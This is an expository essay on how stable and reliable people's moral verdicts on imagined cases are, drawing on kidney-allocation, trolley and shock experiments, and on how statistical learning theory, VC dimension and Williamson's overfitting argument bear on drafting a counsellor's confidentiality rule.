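The simplest way to test whether a person's judgments are steady is to give them the same case many times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features at random to make participants less likely to recognise a pair they had already judged.

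The analysis included 19 people in one study and 52 in another, after excluding everyone who had answered fewer than half the questions. In the larger study, the six pairs appeared twice per session, so participants who finished judged each pair about twenty times. The table shows an easy pair and a hard one.

| | Easy pair: patient A | Easy pair: patient B | Hard pair: patient A | Hard pair: patient B |
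|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |
| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Boerstler and colleagues measured a participant's stability on a pair as the percentage of answers that matched the participant's more frequent choice of patient. Stability averaged at least 99% on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the three hard pairs, so 12% to 14% of answers on the hard pairs went against the participant's usual choice. In the smaller study, only one pair really divided people, and 10% of answers on that pair did so. The paper's abstract gives a slightly wider range, 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

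Someone who asks a question only twice will see more disagreement than these percentages suggest. The averages and spreads in the larger study imply that two answers picked at random from one person's answers to a hard pair would differ about one time in five.

Like disagreement between judges, these changes set a minimum number of errors. A participant who chooses patient A fourteen times and patient B six times is wrong at least six times, unless the two patients' claims are equal.

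Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On the hard pair in the table, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, while the others took 9.1. Participants also had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental selections probably explain little. The number of differences between the patients was not decisive either, since the two patients in the easy pair above differ on all five features.

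Answers changed most when the choice was close. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. Participants whose scores for the two patients in a hard pair were further apart tended to change their answers less (the rank correlation was 0.54). Part of this link may be automatic, because the weights came partly from the same changing answers, but it is consistent with the longer response times. The pattern is fairly reassuring, because a wrong choice between two patients with nearly equal claims is a smaller mistake than a wrong choice in an easy pair. It is less reassuring for the counsellor's search for a threshold, where most questions were close.

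The wavering also affected the overall pattern of a person's choices. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical rule to each session and applied it to every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, rules from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because sixty answers are too few to determine a rule exactly, but rules fitted to simulated sessions from a perfectly consistent judge agreed on 89%. Rules for two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%.

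These were small groups of online volunteers making one kind of choice. But the kidney researchers cite earlier work on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their verdict when asked again.

Broad tendencies in a person's judgments are steadier than verdicts on single cases. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that uses answers to a set of dilemmas to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and general preference for inaction. When American online workers answered such a set twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at .81 for consequences and .84 for norms, but only .41 for the preference for inaction. A drafter's answers are therefore a more reliable guide to whether she generally puts safety above confidentiality than to what she thinks about a particular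 client.

Noise also makes it harder to tell which principle lies behind a verdict. Psychologists often treat a decision to sacrifice one person for several as evidence of reasoning about consequences, and a refusal as evidence of a rule against causing harm. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that this inference holds only if nobody reasons one way and answers the other by mistake. If people split evenly on a dilemma, half may hold each principle, everyone may hold the same principle and apply it badly, or they may all be guessing. The kidney data make the assumption of error-free answers hard to defend for close cases. A drafter who finds one odd verdict among her six should have that case judged again before adding a clause to fit it.

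### Order and wording

Verdicts also vary with how a case is presented. Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems, which are imagined cases about sacrificing one person to save several. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever, but far fewer accept pushing the man. People who read the footbridge case first tend to judge pulling the lever more harshly, perhaps because they want to be consistent.

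In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of cases influenced professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though philosophers know these cases well and spend years learning to judge them carefully. They gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of cases in different orders. The cases concerned harm as a means and harm as a side effect, acts and omissions, and the part that luck plays in blame.

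Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked whether participants endorsed general principles related to the cases, such as that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had read the cases. This matters for rules drawn from imagined cases because an irrelevant feature of the procedure affected which rules the philosophers endorsed.

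*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) added a test of wording that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in 1981. In the test, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and officials can choose a programme with a certain result or one that gambles on saving everybody. When the certain programme is described as saving 200 people, most people choose it (72% did in the original experiment). When it is described as meaning that 400 people will die, which is the same result, most prefer the gamble (only 22% chose the certain programme).

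The philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion.

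These results come from puzzles that psychologists already knew to be sensitive to order or wording, so they do not show how much order matters for an average case. Order probably matters little for the client who has bought a knife. It is more likely to matter for the old stabbing, which the counsellor judged last, after a case about a planned attack. She might have been calmer about it if she had begun with the client who drinks.

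A drafter who judges the cases in only one order can't tell whether that order affected her verdicts. Two colleagues can judge the same cases in opposite orders, and any case on which they disagree deserves another look. The drafter can also reword a case to favour the other side, for example by changing "warn the partner" to "break the client's confidence", and check whether her verdict changes.

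### The dispute over unusual cases

Edouard Machery built a general argument on findings like these in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. He objects to the cases philosophers choose, not to people's judgment in general. These cases tend to have features that interfere with judgment. They are often unusual, and they separate things that normally go together, as in a case where shoving someone off a bridge saves lives. Irrelevant details may also influence the verdict. Machery pointed to experiments in which verdicts varied with the order or wording of cases, or with the culture, age or personality of the people judging them. He concluded that philosophers should suspend judgment about many of their cases.

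Joshua Knobe interprets the evidence differently. He helped found experimental philosophy, which studies such verdicts with the methods of psychology. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), he argued that the early reports of instability were misleading. For example, a small study in 2001 reported that students of East Asian descent disagreed with Western students about cases like that of the woman and the stopped clock, but larger studies did not confirm this. One of them, led by Machery himself, found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States mostly share the philosophers' verdict.

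Machery and Stephen Stich replied in 2022 that Knobe had given a misleading picture of the research, since many other studies do report differences between groups. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put trolley problems to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, participants were more willing to pull the lever than to push the man, but the proportion who accepted each action varied considerably. The two sides are to some extent counting different things, since Knobe can cite the shared ordering and Machery the varying proportions. A drafter can use the ordering to support a rule that treats pushing as worse than pulling a lever, but not to decide whether to permit either.

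The findings themselves have replicated fairly well. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Florian Cova and colleagues (2018) had 20 research teams repeat 40 published studies, and about 70% of the studies gave the original result. In a similar project on psychology in 2015, fewer than half did. Findings about changes in the content of a case replicated more often than findings about the circumstances in which people read it. This gives Knobe some support, because it suggests that people respond more dependably to the case itself than to those circumstances.

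However, a finding about a group can replicate perfectly even when some of its members change their minds. Suppose 60 of 100 counsellors say "disclose" about a case. A month later, ten of them have switched to "keep silent", and ten of the other 40 have switched to "disclose". The survey gives 60% both times, although a fifth of the counsellors contradicted themselves. Knobe's evidence mostly concerns averages of this kind, so it is compatible with the wavering in the kidney study. It can reassure someone who consults a large panel, but a drafter who relies on her own verdict about a hard case still risks reaching a different one if she judges the case again.

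### Cases that nobody can judge

Some imagined cases are so artificial that a verdict on them means very little. *Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used* (Lang and Baum, 1992) describes this problem in a program trained to recognise handwritten digits. The program took a picture of a "5" and a picture of a "7" and made a picture between them, and a person had to say which digit it was. The answer determined which half of the range the program searched next, just as the counsellor's answers narrowed the search for her threshold.

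The method had worked in simulations, where a computer supplied the answers. But it also needed reliable answers for pictures between a "5" and a "7", which were blurs that looked like neither, and people could not label them sensibly. These pictures also hardly mattered, since nobody writes a digit that is half "5" and half "7".

The counsellor could do the same thing to herself. If she varies consent by degrees, she may end up imagining a client who has agreed to 50% of a disclosure. If she forces herself to say "disclose" or "keep silent", her answer will be arbitrary, and so will the line drawn by a rule that treats it as a real verdict. Unlike the blurred digits, ambiguous consent does occur. A real client may say "do what you think best" and look unhappy about it. She would do better to imagine that client, whose behaviour gives her something to judge, and to allow "I can't tell" as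 an answer.

### When the case is real

People may judge a clear case consistently and still act differently when they face it. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which this difference was very large. Each participant received £20 and made twenty decisions about electric shocks to another person. For each decision, they could spend up to £1 to weaken the shock, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. They kept what they did not spend, and a random draw at the end could multiply it by up to ten.

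Twenty people made these decisions believing that the shocks were real. They had met the other person, who was working with the researchers, and had felt a mild sample shock. After each decision they watched a recording of the shock that they thought was live video. Another 26 people read a short description and said whether they would spend the money or keep it. Those who read the description would have kept £1.53 on average, whereas those who believed the shocks were real kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers would have kept any money, but all twenty of the others did. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

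Besides being imaginary, the description asked a single broad question, while the real experiment offered twenty small decisions, which made it easy to compromise. To see which differences mattered, the researchers tested increasingly detailed imagined versions. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and went through all twenty decisions, knowing the money and the shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much money as the people who believed everything was real.

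The groups were so small that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. People may also keep more imaginary money because they know nobody will be hurt and treat the task as a game. But the result suggests that much of the gap arose because the description had so little detail. If so, someone writing a rule about confidentiality would do better to act out a conversation with a client than to judge a two-line summary.

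Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* that making a case more familiar does not always help. They first asked 1,215 people about imagined cases. In one, a man could divert a train from five people towards one. In another, set on a game show, he could press a button that saved five contestants' winnings but cost a sixth contestant his. The man was either an onlooker or someone already involved, such as a passenger on the train or a contestant in the game. More people said that he should divert the train if he was involved than if he was an onlooker, but the opposite was true of pressing the button in the game show, which respondents found more believable.

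The researchers then staged a real quiz with 202 people, in which winners were due to receive £10. When six players had won, the quiz stopped, and the experimenters announced that five of them would lose their money unless someone pressed a button that took it from the sixth instead. Among the observers who took a side, 67% said that a player should press the button and 47% said that an audience member should. The difference was in the same direction as for the imagined train and the opposite direction from the imagined game show, so the outlandish case predicted the real pattern better than the realistic one did. However, these percentages come from only 91 observers, and when the researchers compared everybody's average ratings, the difference could have been due to chance.

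The people who could press the button were more willing to act than the observers thought they should be. Of the players with a button, 79% pressed it, as did 77% of the audience members. Gold and colleagues did not ask the people who could press it what they ought to do, because they feared the answers would only justify what those people had done. Some may have pressed against their own judgment, or having the power to decide may have changed that judgment. The same could happen with professional rules, because the people who write them are often not the ones who have to act on them.

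### Mice, and then people

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared people's imagined verdicts with the same people's real choices, which neither of the previous experiments did. First, 208 students rated ten imagined dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. An experimenter told them that in twenty seconds a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice, unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know this. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation.

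Of those who read about the mice, 34% declined to redirect the shock, compared with 16% of those who faced real mice. The ratings of imagined dilemmas predicted answers about the imagined mice. Each one-unit increase in the score multiplied the odds of redirecting the shock by 2.14. For the real mice the figure was 1.35, which chance could easily explain. However, students who had approved of sacrificing one for several in the imagined dilemmas reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision in the laboratory.

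Bostyn and colleagues concluded that imagined dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Critics objected that a clear link in one group and an unclear link in another do not show that the links differ. When two critics compared the links directly, they found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that their results were inconclusive on this point. They had not designed the study for that comparison, which had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They still maintained that the link with real behaviour was weak at best. The difference between 34% and 16% does not depend on the disputed comparison.

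Other critics, Bialek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), questioned what such experiments are for. They argued that imagined dilemmas remain informative even if few people ever face one, because people still judge those who do. This is a fair defence of using the dilemmas to study how people think, but it doesn't help a clinic whose staff will have to act on the rule.

On average, the students in the laboratory also thought it slightly more likely than not that the mice would not be shocked, although most felt very uncomfortable and the results were similar without the most sceptical students. People may also choose differently when the victims are human. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, by Bostyn and others, therefore reports two larger studies with 794 participants and real shocks to people. Two volunteers were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could do nothing, or walk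 up to a third volunteer and press a button on that person's shoulder to send the shock there instead.

This time the answers to imagined dilemmas did predict what people chose, "moderately" according to the abstract. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers, Bostyn called the link "only very modest". Either description is compatible with the weak link in the mouse study, which may have been too small to distinguish that link from chance.

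Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again with the same volunteers. About a third of them switched. Many explained that somebody had now suffered and somebody else had not, and they wanted to share out the pain, so their switching was not just more noise. The second case differed from the first in its history, which was relevant to these participants. Participants also mentioned other considerations that descriptions of trolley problems rarely include. Some thought that pain was easier to bear in company, so the two volunteers sitting together were better off than the one sitting alone.

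In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found a link between imagined and real choices over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered imagined trolley problems four or five years earlier and gave them choices in which the trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses. He used fifteen combinations of bonuses on the two tracks and carried out some of the choices. The earlier answers were statistically significant predictors of the later choices. But about 80% of the participants came from the extremes of a personality scale, which may make the link look stronger than it would be in an ordinary group. Losing a dollar is also much less serious than losing a life or receiving a painful shock.

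Gawronski and Ng describe the evidence that imagined dilemmas predict real behaviour as mixed, which still seems right. The larger and more recent studies find a link, so a person's imagined verdicts help predict what that person will do. They are less useful for predicting how many people will do it, because the overall proportions can shift a great deal between imagined and real dilemmas.

Economists have studied a similar gap for longer. They often ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river, and people tend to overstate the amount, which economists call hypothetical bias. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies that had measured both imagined and actual payments by the same method. In the median comparison, the imagined payment was 1.35 times the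 actual one, though a minority of comparisons had much higher ratios. In the experiment with the £20, people imagined spending about £18.50 to prevent the shocks, while those who believed the shocks were real spent about £7.50, a ratio of roughly 2.5. That experiment is therefore a poor guide to the typical size of the gap, at least for money.

### What a gap shows

A rule may be meant to capture what people ought to do rather than predict what they will do, so a conflict between an imagined verdict and a real choice does not necessarily count against the rule. Gold and colleagues point out that a difference between responses cannot show which is correct.

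The £20 experiment is the clearest case for trusting imagination. Few people would defend giving a stranger painful shocks for a few pounds, and John Rawls would have excluded the real decisions because the people who made them stood to gain. But those who only read about the choice had no money at stake, so perhaps some of them never weighed it. This matters more when what a person stands to lose is a legitimate consideration. A counsellor who imagines losing her career by warning a stranger may say "disclose" without seriously considering that loss. If she hesitates in the real case, she may be giving it proper weight.

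Nobody stood to gain in the mouse experiment, which makes the argument for the real choice stronger. The students in the laboratory could see the animals and had to live with the result. Bostyn and colleagues suggested that people who only imagine such a choice may misjudge it because they have never experienced anything like it, or may answer partly to look virtuous. Someone who believes it is wrong to inflict harm even to prevent more of it will instead think that a twenty-second countdown pushed people into doing something they had rightly rejected when they were calm. Readers' opinions about which choice was the mistake are therefore likely to depend on what they think about sacrificing one to save several, which is the question the cases were supposed to help settle.

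A drafter can partly avoid this circle by deciding in advance what would make any verdict suspect, such as haste, fear, personal gain or missing facts, and then applying the same list to imagined and real verdicts. With the mice, she has reason to doubt both the real choices, which were hasty, and the imagined ones, which lacked detail, so neither is clearly more trustworthy. With the £20, personal gain is a strong reason to doubt the real choices. This method won't settle every conflict, but it stops her from discarding a verdict just because she dislikes it.

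Both verdicts may also be right, because they concern different cases. Suppose the counsellor imagined the bus driver with blackouts and decided to disclose, but kept silent when his sister actually came to see her. If she kept silent because the sister threatened to sue, her imagined verdict was probably the better one. If the sister mentioned that her brother had already handed in his keys, the real case contained a fact that the imagined one lacked, and the rule needs to allow for it. The counsellor can check whether that fact matters by adding it to the imagined case and judging the case again. The researchers who enriched the £20 scenario did something similar, but they added many details at once and so could not tell which ones mattered.

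Even a clinic that trusts its verdict on an imagined case has to expect that staff will sometimes fail to follow it. If they are likely to keep silent out of fear, telling them more firmly to disclose may achieve little. The clinic could instead require them to refer such cases to a colleague who faces no threat of a lawsuit.

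## Fitting a rule to the verdicts

After choosing and judging her cases, a drafter looks for a rule that reproduces her verdicts. The counsellor's revised rule matched her verdicts on all six imagined cases. But an elaborate enough rule can match any set of verdicts, including mistaken ones, so a match alone proves little. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can generalise from examples, offers a way to calculate how strongly a good fit supports trusting the rule on new cases.

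### What a perfect fit guarantees

Suppose a drafter starts with a fixed, finite set of candidate rules, *H*, and picks one that gives the right verdict on all of *n* cases. Suppose also that the cases are a random sample from the mix in which people will use the rule, that each case is independent of the others, and that every verdict is correct. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate of the chosen rule ≤ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

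Here |*H*| is the number of candidates, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the risk she accepts that an unlucky sample will mislead her.

For the proof, a rule counts as bad if its error rate is above some level ε. A bad rule gets one random case right with probability less than 1 − ε, and it gets all *n* right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−ε*n*). With |*H*| candidates, the chance that at least one bad rule gets all *n* cases right is therefore at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*n*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

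With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, ln 1,000 is about 6.9 and ln 20 is about 3.0, so the bound is 9.9/*n*. The table gives the upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the error rate of a rule that fits all *n* cases.

| Candidate rules | 6 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | no guarantee | 34% | 8% |

A rule's error rate may be much lower than its bound, but the drafter cannot count on that. Even if the counsellor had written her rule before judging any case and had drawn her six cases at random, a perfect fit would have ruled out only error rates above 50%.

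If the best candidate still gets some cases wrong, the guarantee is weaker. The candidate's true error rate may exceed its error rate on the sample by up to √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)), which is 16 percentage points for 1,000 candidates and 200 cases. Reducing that margin to five points takes nearly 2,000 cases.

Imagined cases break all of these conditions to some degree. People choose which cases to imagine, so the mix differs from that of real cases. Six variants of one stabbing are not independent. Some verdicts are wrong, if only because people waver on close cases. A drafter may also withdraw a verdict because it conflicts with her rule, as the counsellor did with the old stabbing. Her rule then fits the remaining verdicts partly because she withdrew that one.

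Even a random sample of a clinic's files would not fully meet the first condition, because introducing a rule can change the cases. In their review of the book *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson gave the example of predicting lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The prediction may work well until a government makes everyone wash their clothes. Similarly, clients who learn that counsellors report violent plans may stop mentioning them.

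### Clauses written after the verdicts

Drafters rarely fix the set of candidate rules in advance. They read the verdicts, notice one that the rule doesn't fit and add a clause for it, which weakens the bound's guarantee for unseen cases.

Suppose that cases have ten yes-or-no features, and that a clause can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible clauses. If the rule is a single clause, the drafter needs about 280 random cases to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. If she allows two clauses joined by "or", she needs about 500, and each further clause adds about 220. If she allows any rule the ten features can express, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, and she needs more than 14,000 cases.

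*H* has to include every rule the counsellor might have chosen if the verdicts had been different, not only the rules she actually tried. She considered adding a clause about serious past crimes and decided against it. She would probably have added it if she had felt surer of her verdict, and other surprising verdicts would have led her to other clauses. If she would have found a clause to suit any verdict, a perfect fit was certain from the start and is no evidence for the rule.

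Counting doesn't work for families with infinitely many rules, such as "disclose when the likelihood of serious harm is at least *t*", where *t* can be any number. In the late 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure that does, now called the VC dimension. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni explain it in *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”* (2009), a summary of the book that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reviewed. A family of rules shatters a set of cases if, for every way of assigning verdicts to those cases, some rule in the family fits all the verdicts. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

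The threshold family can match either verdict on a single case. But if one case has a likelihood of 30 and another has a likelihood of 60, no threshold yields "disclose" for the first and "keep silent" for the second. The family's VC dimension is therefore one, although it contains infinitely many rules. A family with both a lower and an upper limit has a VC dimension of two, because it can match any verdicts on two cases but not "disclose, keep silent, disclose" on three. If the drafter can add exceptions for individual cases without limit, the family can match any verdicts on any number of cases, and its VC dimension is infinite.

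Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that if the VC dimension is finite, one can calculate how many random cases are enough for the best-fitting rule to do almost as well as the best rule in the family, whatever the mix of cases. They also proved that if it is infinite, no number of cases is enough for every mix.

In *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher of science Michael Strevens describes VC dimension as a measure of "wiggle room". Even a short formula can have a lot of it. The family of waves *y* = *a* sin *bx* has only two adjustable numbers, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can pass close to almost any set of points. A short rule in words can be equally flexible. "Disclose when it is reasonable to do so" fits every verdict, because each reader decides what is reasonable. The counsellor's word "likely" also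 leaves some room, though less.

A drafter may still sometimes be right to add a clause. Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation arranges families of rules from narrow to wide and scores each rule on how well it fits the verdicts and how narrow a family contains it. A drafter who followed this method would add a clause that corrected many verdicts, but not one that corrected a single verdict.

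### Reliability as the standard

Harman and Kulkarni used this theory to criticise reflective equilibrium. They asked, as Nelson Goodman had, how people justify methods of reasoning from observed cases to new ones. They accepted that people adjust their methods and opinions until these cohere, but cited considerable evidence that the results are "fragile and unreliable". In experiments by the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, for example, people who decided an invented lawsuit also shifted their views on the separate disputed points, until most of those views favoured the side they had chosen. If an early impression had been different, their other views might have shifted to support the opposite verdict just as consistently.

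Harman and Kulkarni would instead judge a method by its reliability, or how likely its conclusions are to be correct. They added that it is hard to be in reflective equilibrium while doubting that one's methods are reliable. A defender of wide reflective equilibrium can accept this and treat the belief that her method is reliable as one more belief that has to cohere with the others, but she still needs a way to find out whether the method is reliable.

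For moral and professional rules, it is difficult to find examples whose correct verdicts are already known. The statistician Glenn Shafer asked how learning theory could help a juror. In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009), Harman and Kulkarni answered that it would first need such examples, and they wondered whether experienced judges could supply them. A clinic could similarly ask its senior counsellors for verdicts and measure how reliably a rule matches them, but it still would not know whether those verdicts are correct.

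Strevens had two other doubts. Learning theory often justifies a method by showing that it succeeds in the long run, but a passenger boarding an aircraft wants to know whether today's aerodynamics is right. Harman and Kulkarni replied that a rule chosen by a good method, together with the features of a new case, provides one kind of evidence about that case. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson noted that the central results of Vapnik's theory concern limited samples, although the book mostly describes the long run. A bound for 200 cases is more useful to the passenger than a guarantee about infinitely many, but it still describes how often the procedure works, not how probable it is that a particular rule is good.

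Strevens also questioned whether VC dimension captures what scientists mean by simplicity. Newton's theory of gravity is a standard example of a simple theory, yet it can accommodate awkward observations if astronomers attribute them to an unseen body. This worked when they proposed Neptune but failed when they proposed Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Harman and Kulkarni answered that they regard VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity, and that learning theory is only one part of an account of inductive reasoning. Their answer seems right, and it suits a drafter well enough, since she needs to know whether her rule could have fitted any set of verdicts, not whether it is elegant.

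### Judging new cases without a general rule

Harman and Kulkarni also discussed a method that avoids general rules, which Vapnik called transduction. Someone who has judged forty cases and now faces three new ones needs verdicts only on those three, and she can use the fact that these three have come up as well as the forty she has judged. If the new cases fall into two clear groups, for instance, she might place the boundary between the groups rather than through one of them. Harman and Kulkarni thought that people sometimes reason like this, and that it might make sense of one sort of moral particularism, the view that good moral judgment does not consist in applying principles.

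The philosopher Paul Thagard took transduction to include any reasoning that goes directly from old cases to new ones, such as analogy. Harman and Kulkarni used the word more narrowly. They pointed out that judging each new case by the most similar old ones still amounts to a rule, because it fixes a verdict for every case that could arise. Transduction differs in that the set of new cases influences the verdicts, even though nobody yet knows the right answers to those cases.

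That is also its drawback for a clinic, because the verdict on one client could depend on which other clients came in that week. Staff and clients could not know in advance what would stay confidential, and that knowledge is much of what people want from a confidentiality rule. Transduction is better suited to deciding a particular batch of cases than to telling others how to decide.

### Whether different people reach the same rule

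Computer models of reflective equilibrium offer another way to study how much the outcome depends on where a person starts. In the model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, a person has a set of commitments, which include verdicts on cases, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores each combination on three things: how well the theory accounts for the current commitments, how systematic the theory is (how much follows from how few principles), and how faithful the commitments are to the ones the person began with. The overall score is a weighted sum:

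score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

The model alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and choosing the best commitments for the current theory. It stops when neither changes.

A simplified calculation with invented scores shows how this works for the old stabbing. If the counsellor keeps her verdict and adds a clause, systematicity is 0.5 and faithfulness is 1. If she withdraws the verdict and keeps the shorter rule, systematicity is 0.7 and faithfulness is 5/6, because she keeps five of her six verdicts. Both options account for all the remaining verdicts. Withdrawing gains 0.2 × *s* and loses 0.17 × *f*, where *s* and *f* are the weights she gives to systematicity and faithfulness, so it scores higher if she weights them equally. If she cares twice as much about faithfulness as about systematicity, she should add the clause.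 Two people with identical verdicts can therefore reach different rules because they weigh these aims differently.

In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used a model of this kind to simulate people with different starting commitments. The process increased agreement but did not lead them all to one result. He concluded that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position, but not just any position. This partly answers the charge of fragility, though simulated agents who follow the procedure exactly may be steadier than real people. Greater agreement also does not show that the resulting rules are more accurate, because people who all start with the same mistaken verdict may all converge on a rule that preserves it.

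### Accommodating false verdicts

Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers as a profession have been too ready to preserve mistaken verdicts. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of a book published the following year, he compares their methods with fitting a curve to measurements. An equation with enough adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any finite set of points. The curve then passes through any mistaken measurements too, and it usually misses the next measurement. A scientist who adds another coefficient after each miss may get wilder and wilder curves.

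A scientist who insists on a straight line will miss most of the points by a little, but a badly mistaken measurement will lie far from the line, so she can check it. A flexible curve would bend to fit the mistaken point too, and she wouldn't notice the error. Williamson therefore advises philosophers to accept a looser fit, because they can't expect to eliminate all their errors by being more careful.

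Williamson thinks many of these errors come from heuristics, quick ways of answering a question that are usefully reliable but sometimes fail. *Heuristics* (2023), another chapter, illustrates one with a short story. A man wolf-whistles at a woman called Mary while she is in London, and she steps towards him and slaps him. Asked where she was when she slapped him, readers answer "in London", although the story places her there only when the man whistles. They assume that one step makes no difference. Williamson calls this the persistence heuristic and sums it up as "Small changes don't matter". People could hardly manage without it, since nobody can keep rechecking everything, but it occasionally fails, as it would if Mary's step took her out of London.

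The same heuristic produces an ancient paradox. A man with a full head of hair is not bald, and it seems obvious that losing one hair never makes anyone bald. If so, a man can lose his hairs one at a time until none remain and still not be bald. Some philosophers accept the verdict on single hairs and change logic to accommodate it. In one such theory, a sentence can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, so "he is bald" gradually becomes truer as the hair falls out. For words that are vague in several ways, such as "religion", theorists may need degrees of truth in several dimensions.

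Williamson keeps ordinary logic and gives up the verdict that one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not. *Biting Bullets*, Daniel Greco's essay on the book, explains that this commits Williamson to an exact number of hairs that separates the bald from everyone else, though nobody can know what it is. Greco remarks that most people find this hard to believe, but the persistence heuristic would make it seem incredible even if it were true. Similarly, when a counsellor sets a threshold for disclosure, it seems absurd that one percentage point could ever matter, but her rule implies that it does at the threshold.

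Williamson admits that the comparison with curves is imperfect here, because changing logic to save a verdict usually produces a theory that implies less, whereas a flexible curve makes definite predictions that turn out wrong. His example of philosophers trying to define knowledge is closer to the original problem. After philosophers accepted that the woman with the stopped clock does not know the time, some added a condition that the belief must not depend on a false assumption, such as that the clock is working. Others then imagined a man who looks at the only real barn in a district full of convincing barn fronts. He seems to assume nothing false about the barn in front of him, but many philosophers judged that he does not know it is a barn, so they added further conditions.

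Someone added a condition whenever a definition let in too much, or an alternative whenever it left out too much. The definitions became so complicated that working out whether one applied to a case was slow and difficult, although small children use the word "know" without effort. The series showed no sign of converging. Williamson accepts the verdict on cases like the stopped clock, and thinks that no definition of this kind is correct, including the original.

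### Deciding which verdict is the error

Anyone can save a favourite theory by dismissing the verdicts against it as errors, so Williamson sets a demanding standard for such dismissals. Someone defending the old definition of knowledge by blaming a heuristic would have to identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces the verdict they reject. They would also have to explain why the word "know" refers to what the definition describes even though people don't use the word that way. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do this.

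The first three demands apply equally to a drafter. The counsellor suspected that anger had influenced her verdict on the old stabbing. She could test this by judging unrelated cases in which a client has done something disgusting but poses no danger. If she tends to say "disclose" there too, she has evidence, independent of the rule, against her original verdict.

In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson describes a heuristic that matters especially for rules about what to do. People often combine reasons as if each counted for the same amount whatever other reasons are present. This gives wrong results when one reason changes the force of another. For example, a client's consent is normally a strong reason to disclose, and a threat from his brother, taken alone, seems to be another. But if the client consents only because of the threat, his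 consent may count for nothing.

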